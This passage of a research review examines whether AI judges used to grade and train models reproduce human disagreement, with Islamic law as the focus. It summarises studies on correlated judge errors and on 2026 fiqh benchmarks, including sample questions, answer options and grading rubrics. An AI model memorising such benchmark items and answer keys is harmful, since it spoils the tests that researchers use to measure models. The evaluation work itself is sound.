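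For each disputed question, a published record would list the answers that the AI judge accepts, the test they passed, who applied the test, and when. An entry on the triple divorce could show that the four Sunni schools count it as three divorces, that the Ja'fari school counts it as one at most, and that Egyptian courts have counted it as one since 1929. A jurist who thought an opinion was missing would know which entry to challenge and whom to ask.

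## Whether AI judges reproduce human disagreement

A list of accepted answers helps an AI judge only with the questions on the list. On other questions, the judge relies on what it learned in training, and developers often hope that its verdicts will resemble the opinions of a well-chosen group of people. If they do, the judge should give clear verdicts where people agree and uncertain ones where they disagree. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with conflicting results.

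Part of the conflict comes from the word "collapse", which can mean three different things. Suppose 50 Hanafi and 50 Shafi'i jurists use a scale from 1 to 5 to grade two well-written answers about the funeral prayer for an absent person, and each side prefers its own school's answer. AI judges could then fail in these ways:

- **One verdict per question:** A judge declares one answer the winner, although the jurists are evenly divided.
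- **Narrow scores:** The jurists use the whole scale, but a judge gives almost everything a 3 or a 4.
- **A shared preference:** Ten judges from different developers all favour the same school's answer.

One of these can occur without the others. A judge that picked a winner at random would give a single verdict each time but would have no preference. An individual jurist also gives a single verdict, so doing this isn't a fault in itself, but it becomes a fault when the AI judge replaces the whole group of jurists.

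A shared preference is the most serious of the three for training because it moves every model in the same direction. A narrow range of scores matters much less, at least with GRPO, where halving all of a judge's scores would leave the advantages unchanged.

### Winners where people are split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of chatbot answers that people compared or rated. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as divisive if people disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everybody saw a tie or only a slight difference. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divisive.

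They then gave pairs to an AI judge that could name a winner or call a tie. It named a winner this often:

| How people rated the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| They disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge could recognise a tie, since it picked a winner less often when most people had called a tie. But it treated strong disagreement much like agreement. The 57.3% for HelpSteer2 suggests that it was slightly less likely to pick a winner when disagreement was milder.

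This is a clear case of one verdict per question, but few of the disagreements were about right and wrong. In a sample of them, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting and ambiguous requests were also common factors. Only about one disagreement in twenty was over whether the model should have refused a request.

When people disagreed about whether an answer that complied with a sensitive request was better than one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. It gave answers that covered several interpretations of an unclear request an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify. A similar judge might mark down a chatbot for asking which school the user follows, even though that is sometimes the most useful reply.

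Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a range of scores instead of a single one. This improved the models' ability to identify divisive pairs in MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615, a modest gain on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The researchers recommend removing divisive examples from general tests of ability. That is reasonable if the disagreement is about formatting, but it would remove most of the interesting questions from a test of Islamic law.

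### Judges that agree with one another

Developers often take agreement between AI judges as a sign that the judges are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 judges, of which 15 were base models and 27 were variants that used further training, worked examples or recalibration. The judges graded Indian-language answers from two collections.

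The most informative comparison uses 1,182 answers in eight languages, on health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated each answer separately, so the researchers could compare judges with individual people. Only five of the 42 judges graded this collection. The figures below are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| What they graded | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
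|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, AI judges agree with one another as much as people do. If AI judges and people were all making noisy estimates of the same thing, an AI judge should agree with a person about as much as two people agree with each other. Agreement between AI judges and people is only 58% of that level, which suggests that the AI judges share a preference that people do not.

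Task quality covers whether an answer met checkable requirements, and here the AI judges reached 88% of the level of agreement between people, so the result does not show that AI judges are unreliable in general. The two kinds of rubric also aren't cleanly separated. People agreed no better on whether an answer contained an invented fact, which seems checkable, than they did on language.

The researchers took care to compare each judge with one person at a time, rather than with the average of all three. Using the average would have raised the figure for task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. The judges would then have seemed better than human only because an average is less noisy than one person's score.

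The judges' scores also varied too little, with a spread between 69% and 78% of a typical person's, depending on the rubric. On the other collection, of health advice, the researchers trained three open models to grade more like people. This raised the spread from 32% of the human figure to 108%, but the correlation with human scores only from 0.08 to 0.13. A developer who looked only at the spread would think the training had worked, though the judges still mostly disagreed with people about which answers were better.

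AI judges agreed with one another more than with people in all eight languages, but the size of the gap varied a lot. It was 0.227 in Bengali and only 0.005 in Telugu. Each language had between 60 and 300 answers, so some of this variation may be chance. The contrast with checkable questions also rests on a single rubric.

### Why a larger panel does not close the gap

A natural remedy is to average several judges, so that their individual quirks cancel out. Averaging can't cancel what the judges have in common. If all the raters on a panel have similar spreads and correlate equally with one another, the correlation between the panel's average and one outside person is

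r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where k is the number of raters, r is how well one rater correlates with that person, and ρ is how well the raters correlate with one another. The figures for linguistic acceptability give these results:

| Size of panel | AI judges with another person | People with another person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 0.35 | 0.60 |

AI judges agree with one another about as much as people do, so averaging scores improves AI and human panels by the same factor. An AI panel of any size therefore predicts another person's scores 58% as well as a human panel of the same size. Even an unlimited number of AI judges would predict those scores slightly worse than one person does.

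These figures are calculated from the reported correlations. Mukherjee and colleagues measured panels of up to five AI judges and came to a similar conclusion. On task quality, the average of two judges agreed with the other raters more closely than a single person did. On the other two rubrics, five judges still fell short of a single person, and the researchers estimate that no number of judges would match one person. That estimate may be too pessimistic for hallucinations, where the formula suggests that about eight judges would match one person, though eight people would still do much better than eight judges.

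Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, looked at panels that vote. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, so the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

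9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs; with independent errors, the expected number would be below one. On two similar collections, the best single judge was right more often than the panel.

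Using models from different companies barely helped, and each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from two companies. When the judges reasoned step by step, their errors became more alike, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.9. Human panels did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Kohli estimated the human figures by drawing ten labels at random from each item's hundred, rather than following ten people.

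Because Kohli treats the majority's label as the truth, some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But this can't explain all of them, since the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure for ten open models, which provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges even when they were unanimous. Ignoring this can change a study's conclusion. In one example, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. The result was statistically significant when the votes were treated as 1,000 independent votes (z = 2.03, above the usual threshold of 1.96), but not when they were treated as 100 pairs (z = 1.52). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families did not make errors independent when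 all the judges used the same prompt.

Ten developers who used ten different judges might therefore still train models that mostly favour the same answer.

### How averaging hides disagreement

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by collecting several human ratings, taking the average or median, and measuring how closely the judge agrees with it. Suppose three people give an answer 1, 3 and 5. The median is 3, so a judge that gives a 3 matches it exactly. If each person is compared with the median of the other two, the person who gave a 1 is three points too low and the person who gave a 5 is three points too high. The judge therefore seems better than most of the raters, although it may only be giving scores near the middle.

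*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* measures how much this matters on three collections of software tasks. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. On the half of the messages where people disagreed most about how well the note explained the reason for the change, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, the human figure was 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant. The gap looks larger if GPT-4's figure is compared with the agreement among the people, which was only 0.40.

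Selecting only disputed items can also make an AI judge look better than the human raters. People's ratings differ partly by chance, so selecting items on which they disagreed favours those where chance pushed their ratings unusually far apart. The judge's ratings play no part in the selection, so they aren't affected in this way. To measure the effect, the researchers took summaries of code that three people had rated and treated one of the three as the judge. On summaries where the other two disagreed, this person appeared to outperform them by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python code. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

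Across all items, people did better than the AI judges in each of the nine comparisons, though the difference on code readability could be due to chance. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better than the older judges.

The study does not directly test for any of the three kinds of collapse. In its software tasks, a human stand-in gained the same kind of advantage on disputed items as the AI judge, without any special insight. A judge's high score on such items therefore does not show that it found the correct answers, even if every disputed question has one.

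### Whether models can predict a split

An AI judge may be able to predict that people will disagree and still name a winner because the format requires one, so it helps to ask models about the disagreement directly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this for hate speech, emotions in online comments, and preferences between chatbot answers. A model would estimate, for example, what share of people would label a post as hate speech, and the study compared this with the share who did. If three of five people said yes and the model predicted 90%, it was off by 30 percentage points.

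Researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose training relied heavily on problems with checkable answers. On items where at least a third of people took the minority side, the reasoning models did better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Making them think for longer rarely helped. But chat models did better in 70% of comparisons when told to reason step by step, so reasoning itself was not the problem.

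The researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model disagreed. In most of them, the reasoning model's response relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the written guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's response allowed for people's different backgrounds. This fits the researchers' suggestion that training on problems with one right answer makes models worse at questions with several right answers, though 40 cases can't establish the cause.

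Neither type of model did well. For preferences between chatbot answers, the average error on the most disputed items was 24 percentage points for the reasoning models and 20 for the chat models that reasoned step by step. At least a third of people were in the minority on each of these items, so a model that always predicted an even split would have been off by at most 17 points. ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels, was off by only 9, but it had no such advantage on hate speech.

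Asking a model for a percentage also worked much better than asking the same question ten times and counting the answers. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in repeated answers. The study had four models label the emotion in each of 2,000 online comments 40 times. If the models' uncertainty matched people's, their labels should have varied more on comments that people read in several ways. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on human labels. Adjusting the models' outputs afterwards reduced the difference from the human answers by at most 14%.

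The models in the 2025 study are old, and the 2026 study used small ones, so today's best models may predict disagreement better. The benefit of human labels is more likely to last, because a model can't easily predict how a particular group of people will split.

### Evidence that models hesitate where people do

Two other recent studies found a closer resemblance. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science papers. Each task had 100 texts and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage was about taxes. Thirteen models and the three researchers used the same written instructions.

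On the seven tasks where people were more consistent, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, people agreed with one another at only 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. These results show no sign of the large gap that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

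The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided people. If p is the share of models that answer yes, the study measures their disagreement as

2p(1 − p)

which is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. On the more consistent tasks, the average was 0.075 when the three people were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. On the less consistent tasks, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239. For comparison, an 11–2 vote among the thirteen models gives 0.26. The models' disagreement on these texts was real, but usually lopsided.

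This is good evidence against the idea that models always agree with each other, whether or not people do. Kohli also found a correlation between disagreement among the nine judges and disagreement among people, though it was weak (0.30).

Much of the disagreement that Nakamura and colleagues studied came from vague instructions. When they rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached a similar level. Clearer instructions would also raise agreement on some questions about Islamic law. For example, telling a judge to apply Hanafi law removes most of the ambiguity about the funeral prayer. But this would not settle which school is right, and a model that shows uncertainty when a rule is unclear might not do so when a clear moral question divides people.

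*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to normative questions. The study used 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices, half of them dissents. Three people with legal training answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each opinion, such as whether the justice followed the text of a law or its purpose. Each question had two opposing answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Pairs of them gave the same answer 69% of the time.

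Ten models answered the same questions. For seven of them, the most common mismatch with a person was that the person chose a side and the model answered "hard to say". The other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, more often chose the opposite side. All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the three people split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers.

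These models hesitated in roughly the right places, but most hesitated more than people did. An AI judge that did the same could too often fail to mark a clear mistake. The study doesn't show why the models hesitated. Some may have recognised that an opinion was ambiguous, while others may not have understood it.

The questions were also about what a justice's opinion expressed, not whether the justice was right. The equivalent in fiqh would be asking whether a ruling relies on the wording of a hadith or on the public interest. A model could answer such questions well and still consistently favour one kind of ruling.

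These findings could all be correct. Models matched people more closely when they had detailed instructions or a checkable standard, and less closely when they graded language or helpfulness by their own judgment of quality. The available answers also matter, although Zhang and colleagues let their judge declare a tie and it still picked a winner too often. Newer models may be better, but in the software study they were not consistently so.

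### A test on normative questions

Most of this research concerns the quality of a text or the right label for it:

| Study | What people judged | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which chatbot answer is better | One verdict per question |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | The quality of answers in Indian languages | Narrow scores and a shared preference |
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | Shared errors, which could reflect a shared preference |
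| *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* | The quality of code and notes about code | Whether comparisons with people are fair |
| Ni and colleagues | Hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers | Whether models can predict a split |
| Inoshita and colleagues | Emotions in comments and other texts | Whether a model's answers vary when people's do |
| Nakamura and colleagues | The content of political texts | Whether models disagree where people do |
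| Zheng and colleagues | The legal philosophy in court opinions | Whether models commit to one answer |

Developers could not safely fill the gap with the usual tests for replacing a human rater. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the more careful ones. The test replaces one person's rating of each item with the model's and checks whether agreement on the panel falls by more than a small margin. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, so if the people's agreement is 0.60 and their disagreement 0.40, agreement may fall to 0.56. Across 20 collections and 18 models, the models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each.

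This test checks whether a model preserves what the raters have in common. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority group of raters. On a panel of 80 Hanafi and 20 Shafi'i jurists, an AI judge that always sided with the Hanafis would probably make the panel more consistent. They therefore suggest running the test separately within each group when the aim is to represent different perspectives. For Islamic law, the groups would be the schools.

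An experiment that would settle the matter for fiqh might go like this:

1. Choose 100 questions on which Hanafis and Shafi'is disagree and 100 on which they agree. For each disputed question, write one answer from each school, with the same length, style and quality of argument. For each agreed question, write a correct answer and an incorrect one.
2. Have 25 qualified jurists from each school grade the answers twice, a few weeks apart. Repeating the task would separate lasting disagreement from carelessness.
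3. Have ten judges from different developers grade the same answers several times and in both orders, with the option of calling both acceptable or giving no verdict.
4. Compare each judge with individual jurists whom the researchers have left out of the panel, and not only with the panel's average.

The jurists would need to say both which ruling they follow and which answers they would accept from a student. A Hanafi jurist may give full marks to a well-argued Shafi'i answer. If most jurists did so, an AI judge that failed the answer would be letting disagreement over the ruling affect the grade when the jurists had not.

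The results would show each kind of collapse separately. If the judge named a winner as often on disputed questions as on agreed ones, it would be giving one verdict per question whether or not the jurists disagreed. Comparing the spread of its scores with that of individual jurists would show whether its scores varied too little.

To find a shared preference, the researchers would count how often each AI judge favoured the Hanafi answer. A judge with no preference would choose it about 50 times in 100 forced choices, and between 40 and 60 times in about 95% of such sets. If all ten judges chose it 70 times, largely on the same questions, they would share a preference. If five leaned towards the Hanafi answers and five towards the Shafi'i ones, the group would be unbiased even though each judge was biased. Since real AI judges tend to make the same errors, adding questions would be more useful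 than adding judges.

Someone who believes that one school is usually right could reply that the judges had recognised the better arguments. The researchers could test this by attaching the wrong school's name to some answers. If a judge's preference followed the name rather than the argument, no theory of legal disagreement would justify it.

A last step would be to train ten copies of the same model, each with a different judge, and count how many of their answers to new disputed questions follow each school before and after training. The counts would show whether all ten copies had moved towards the same school.

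## What tests on Islamic law show

Researchers published several new tests of AI on Islamic law in 2026. Most measure how much a model knows, and if they use an AI judge, it only marks the answers. Six works are relevant to disagreement between the schools, but none compares AI judges with jurists from opposing schools.

### Questions on which every answer is correct

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Qur'an, hadith and fiqh. Average accuracy across the three subjects ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy on fiqh alone ranged from 45.2% to 89.1%. Newer models have since replaced most of these and would probably do better.

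The 4,000 fiqh questions come from an encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools by 'Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. Three OpenAI models extracted the rulings, and another checked them against the book. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions and was also tested on them. A professor at al-Azhar reviewed 213 questions and approved 207. Two of the three he rejected credited a ruling to the wrong school. If the sample is typical, a few dozen of the 4,000 have the same error.

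Most of the fiqh questions have one right answer, often because they name a school. For example, one question is about the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The right answer is that it is a communal obligation, which some people can fulfil on behalf of the rest. The wrong options include the Maliki view (recommended) and the Hanbali view (obligatory for each individual). A model has to match each position to the school that holds it, and so does an AI judge.

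GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law in the test by Atif and colleagues, but on these questions it scored lowest on Hanafi law (75.9%) and highest on Hanbali law (83.7%). A model's apparent strength in one school therefore depends partly on where the questions come from and how researchers ask them.

The remaining 800 questions have no wrong answers. Each has four options, one from each school, and the researchers hid the schools' names from the models. In one example, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian, and the options are:

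- Valid, though the guardian may object (Hanafi)
- Invalid, because a guardian is required (Maliki)
- Invalid, because the guardian is an essential part of the contract (Shafi'i)
- Void without a guardian (Hanbali)

Abdelaal and colleagues argue that a model marked down for following a different school from the answer key is "not exhibiting error but reflecting the genuine plurality of the tradition". So they counted how often each model chose each school instead of marking these answers, assuming that a model with no preference would choose each one about 25% of the time.

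Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and the models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32–33% of the time. The models did not all lean towards the same school, which is mildly reassuring if the worry is a shared preference. But they could still share preferences that don't show up in the totals. Two models that each choose every school 25% of the time might pick the same school's answer on every question.

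### Figures that do not fit together

The researchers tested each model's choices with a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from an even split. With 800 questions, an even split is 200 for each school, so

chi-squared = sum over the four schools of (times chosen − 200)² / 200

Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.32. A model would get that by choosing two schools 204 times each and the other two 196 times each.

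GPT-5.1's 35.6% is about 285 choices. Its chi-squared is smallest if it divided the other 515 evenly among the remaining schools, and even then it is

85²/200 + 3 × 28.3²/200 ≈ 48

Because they were testing 26 models, the researchers required stronger evidence than usual before calling a result significant. Their threshold works out at a chi-squared of about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 passed it, with 16.06. That can't be right if the percentages are right:

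| Model | Reported | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nearly even | 0.32 (reported) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The only significant result | 16.06 (reported) |
| Arabic-specialised models | 32–33% Hanafi | At least 21–27 (calculated) |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.6% Hanbali | At least 48 (calculated) |

A chi-squared of 16.06 means Claude Opus 4.5 cannot have chosen any school more than about 31% of the time. Claude would then be less biased than GPT-5.1, even though it is the only model the paper calls significantly biased.

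Both claims could be true if GPT-5.1's percentage came from fewer than about 250 questions. The paper lists 780 questions that compare the schools, yet nearly all the scores for them are multiples of 1/35 (80.0% is 28/35, and 82.9% is 29/35), so the researchers may have scored only part of some categories. Checking this guess would require recalculating the results from the individual answers. If the percentages do cover all 800 questions, more models have a preference than the paper reports.

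Its explanation for the Arabic models is also doubtful. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the models' Hanafi leaning reflects training data from the Gulf, "where Hanafi jurisprudence predominates", but Hanbali law is dominant in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, Maliki law has long been strong in the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain, and Oman is the centre of the Ibadi school. Material from the Gulf should have pushed the models towards Hanbali or Maliki answers. A more likely source is Arabic writing from former Ottoman lands such as Egypt, Syria and Jordan, whose courts applied Hanafi law.

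The leaning may not even be about schools. In the marriage example, three of the four options say that the marriage is invalid. A model that thought "valid" and "invalid" equally likely would choose the Hanafi option half the time, because it is the only one that says "valid". If 28% of the questions looked like this and the rest had four distinct rulings, such a model would choose Hanafi answers

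0.28 × 50% + 0.72 × 25% = 32%

of the time, without any preference for the Hanafi school. To rule this out, the researchers would have to sort the questions by how many different outcomes the options contain.

### What a forced choice leaves out

The prompt required each model to select "the correct answer" and reply with one letter, so a model could not answer that all four were correct. The test therefore measures only which answer a model gives when limited to one. In a free paragraph, GPT-5.1 might have named all four schools, and Gemini 3 Flash might have presented one school's ruling as the whole of Islamic law, but the test doesn't measure this.

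It also can't show how strong a preference is. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that gave the Hanafi option a probability of 26%, and each of the others a little under 25%, would therefore choose the Hanafi option every time, just as it would if it gave that option a probability of 100%.

An even split between the schools may not be what a user needs, either. Suppose a Hanafi woman asks Gemini 3 Flash a hundred such questions without naming her school, and it answers as it did in the test. About 25 answers will come from her school and 75 from the other three. If she follows them all, she may end up combining the schools' rulings in the way that jurists warned against. A model that always chose the Hanafi answer would serve her perfectly and her Maliki neighbour badly, without either of them knowing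 why, and it would have the worst possible chi-squared, 2,400.

These results may apply more to judging than to conversation, because an AI judge that must pick the better of two answers is also making a forced choice. If GPT-5.1 leans towards Hanbali rulings when it picks from a list, it might do the same when it picks between two essays. This is only a suspicion, because a judge may respond to an essay's arguments or style instead of its ruling.

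### Seven schools and one reference answer

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covered more schools: the four Sunni ones, the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia law, and the Zahiri school. An expert in Islamic law drew 271 questions and answers from 38 legal texts, and the team turned them into 718 test items. Nine models answered in their own words. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% correct when the prompt included worked examples.

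GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took both this test and the fiqh questions in IslamicMMLU. They scored between 83% and 86% on IslamicMMLU, which is multiple choice, and between 64% and 66% on this test, where they had to produce the ruling themselves without worked examples. The questions differ, so the format doesn't explain the whole gap, but the models were clearly better at choosing a ruling from a list than at producing one.

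Despite its range, the test barely measures whether models can compare schools. Its largest category, with 267 items, is about whether a named book discusses a named topic. The category for comparisons across schools has only five items, so GPT-5's rise from 20% to 60% when the prompt included worked examples amounts to two more correct answers. The paper's example for this category contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf on whether someone who manages an investor's money may pass the job to somebody else, but both men belong to the Hanafi school.

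Elmahjub and colleagues write that a fair evaluation should judge reasoning by its coherence within each school's method, "rather than against a single correct answer". But their AI judge, OpenAI's o3, compares each response with one reference answer. It gives 2 for a response with all the core elements, 1 for a partly correct response, 0 for one that is inaccurate compared with the reference, and −1 for a refusal. Even on the hardest tasks, it scores the final answer and not the reasoning. The researchers say they do not need several versions of the reference because the judge accepts different wording.

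This is reasonable for most of their questions. A question about the conditions Abu Hanifa sets for a sale on a given page of a given book has one answer. But the grading rules would cause problems if someone reused them for questions that name no school. Every score of 0 also counts as a hallucination, so an established Shafi'i ruling could count as something the model made up.

The reference does protect the judge from accepting false assumptions in a question. The test includes 51 questions with a false assumption built in, such as one that describes a famous Hanafi law book as a major Maliki work and asks about its Maliki features. Six of the nine models accepted the false assumption in more than 40% of these questions, and the worst did so in 86%. A judge with the same weakness and no reference to correct it might reward a fluent essay that treats the Hanafi book as Maliki.

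The researchers chose o3 as the judge because it did best in a small trial against five other models. Two experts then graded 140 answers without seeing each other's marks or o3's. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.73 on the scores, and overall agreement among the experts and o3 was 0.816. This is decent evidence that o3 can tell whether an answer matches a reference, but not that it can handle legitimate disagreement, because the experts worked from the same instructions, which define a correct answer as one that matches.

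### Three judges and questions without disagreement

In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) chose their AI judges more carefully. Their test, IslamicTurathBench, has 3,465 questions from 35 works on seven subjects, including fiqh and legal theory. The AI judges grade answers to the open-ended questions.

A reviewer with master's-level training in Islamic studies compared five candidate judges on 20 open-ended questions, reading each candidate's score and explanation alongside the source text and the reference answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became the regular judges because their faults were different. GPT-5.2 analysed answers well but sometimes accepted departures from the text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was stricter about the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reviewer's judgments best and became the head judge.

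Both regular judges score every answer from 0 to 1. If their scores differ by 0.2 or less, the final score is their average. If the gap is larger, the head judge scores the answer, and that score replaces both. This happened with 18.4% of answers. The regular judges' agreement was still 0.944 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is possible if most answers were clearly right or clearly wrong.

That figure measures agreement between two AI judges. AI judges can agree with one another more than they agree with people, as the research on Indian-language answers found, and only the 20-question trial compared these judges with a human marker. The procedure is also designed to resolve mistakes in marking. If one regular judge gave a Hanafi answer on the funeral prayer a high score and the other gave it a low one, the head judge could only side with one of them.

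Gaben and colleagues mostly avoid this through how they word their questions. They recognise that scholars may give different valid answers, which they say would make scoring unstable, so they name a book, an author or a school wherever they think it necessary. Only 32 of the 772 open-ended questions without a source passage accept any one of several answers or any few from a list. All six fiqh works they used are by Shafi'i authors. This is a sensible way to test whether a model knows Shafi'i law, but it doesn't show what the judges would do with a good Hanafi answer.

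The team also used disagreement between judges to find faulty questions. In a trial run before release, they flagged any question on which the two judges' scores differed by at least 0.5, along with questions that strong models failed or that didn't match their source passage. Experts re-read the 462 flagged questions, found faults in 112, and revised 78 reference answers. They found no fault in about three-quarters of the flagged questions, but a developer could use the same method to look for questions that need several reference answers instead of one.

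Human scholars' results on the test raise a further doubt about the marking. Three professors answered 148 of the questions. They scored 0.748 on open-ended questions answered from memory, but 0.632 when they had the relevant passage in front of them. AI systems did much better with a passage than without one. The professors may have found the questions with passages harder. But they may also have written brief answers that left out points the judges were looking for, in which case the low score reflects the marking as much as their knowledge. Having another professor mark the same answers would help to settle the question.

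### What chatbots say about music

People ordinarily ask chatbots questions without giving them options to choose from or naming a book. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) collected chatbot answers from people in Australia and Britain, who used whichever chatbots they liked. One question was whether Islam allows music. Jurists have long disagreed about this, partly over a hadith that mentions musical instruments and a phrase in the Qur'an about idle talk.

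Some answers said that music is forbidden, others that it is permitted under certain conditions, and the rest that it has a place in Sufi devotion. Conditional permission was the most common answer. ChatGPT and Gemini tended towards it, DeepSeek was more often strict and sounded more certain, and Claude sometimes included the Sufi view. So the ruling a user gets may depend on which model she asks.

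These are loose tendencies, because the participants chose their own chatbots and versions. The question also included the words "Explain different opinions", so the answers do not show whether a chatbot would mention the disagreement unprompted. DeepSeek leaned towards one side despite this instruction. Across the study, chatbots often blended several scholars' views without attributing them.

The chatbots gave much more similar answers about what to do when scholars disagree. They told users to follow qualified scholars, be consistent and avoid shopping for fatwas. Jurists disagreed about part of this advice, even though it sounds neutral. Al-Nawawi let a lay person choose freely between two qualified muftis, while al-Ghazali told her to follow the better one. By all giving roughly the same advice, the chatbots may have hidden a legitimate disagreement.

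### An AI judge beside four scholars

*Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance* (Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of an AI judge. Sixty American Muslims asked ChatGPT religious questions and rated its answers. Four experts with traditional training and an AI judge then reviewed the same 60 answers. The judge had no reference answers to compare them with.

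The experts sorted the questions into three groups: neutral requests for information, taboo subjects such as sex, and "vulnerable" questions from people in distress or with a lot at stake. The researchers then measured agreement, again with Cohen's kappa, on whether an answer needed improvement:

| Questions | Judge and experts | Judge and users | Experts and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.582 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
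| Taboo | 0.557 | 0.063 | 0.149 |
| Vulnerable | 0.638 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The judge was much closer to the experts than the users were. Users objected to 26% of the answers to vulnerable questions, while at least two experts objected to 87% of them. Training a chatbot on users' ratings alone would reward many comforting but mistaken answers.

Each row rests on only about twenty answers, so the differences between rows mean little. The experts' verdict is also a simplification. The researchers call it a majority, but they counted an answer as needing improvement if two of the four experts said so, so an even split counted against the chatbot. Nearly a third of the answers to neutral questions drew an objection from exactly one expert, and the comparison leaves those objections out.

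The experts' comments are more useful than the kappas. ChatGPT sometimes hid a disagreement, as when it told a woman that abortion is permissible for any reason in the first 120 days of pregnancy. The experts pointed out that this is one school's position. At other times it seemed to exaggerate disagreement. It told another woman that scholars disagree about whether the headscarf is obligatory, and the experts replied that classical jurists treated it as an obligation. It also said that a woman may sometimes lead men in prayer, citing a disputed report about a companion named Umm Waraqa. All the experts who reviewed that answer called it misleading, and the user said it had left her "confused and shaken up".

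An AI judge of fiqh has to catch answers that hide real scholarly disagreement as well as answers that invent it. If it rewards every mention of disagreement, it will also reward models for making settled questions look open. Alam and colleagues told their judge to consider whether an answer "acknowledges valid scholarly differences when relevant", which leaves the judge to decide which differences are valid. They also told it to act as a scholar of orthodox Sunni Islam. This limits which differences count as valid, but it might also lead the judge to mark down a correct answer to a Shia user. They did not check whether the judge favoured one Sunni school over another.

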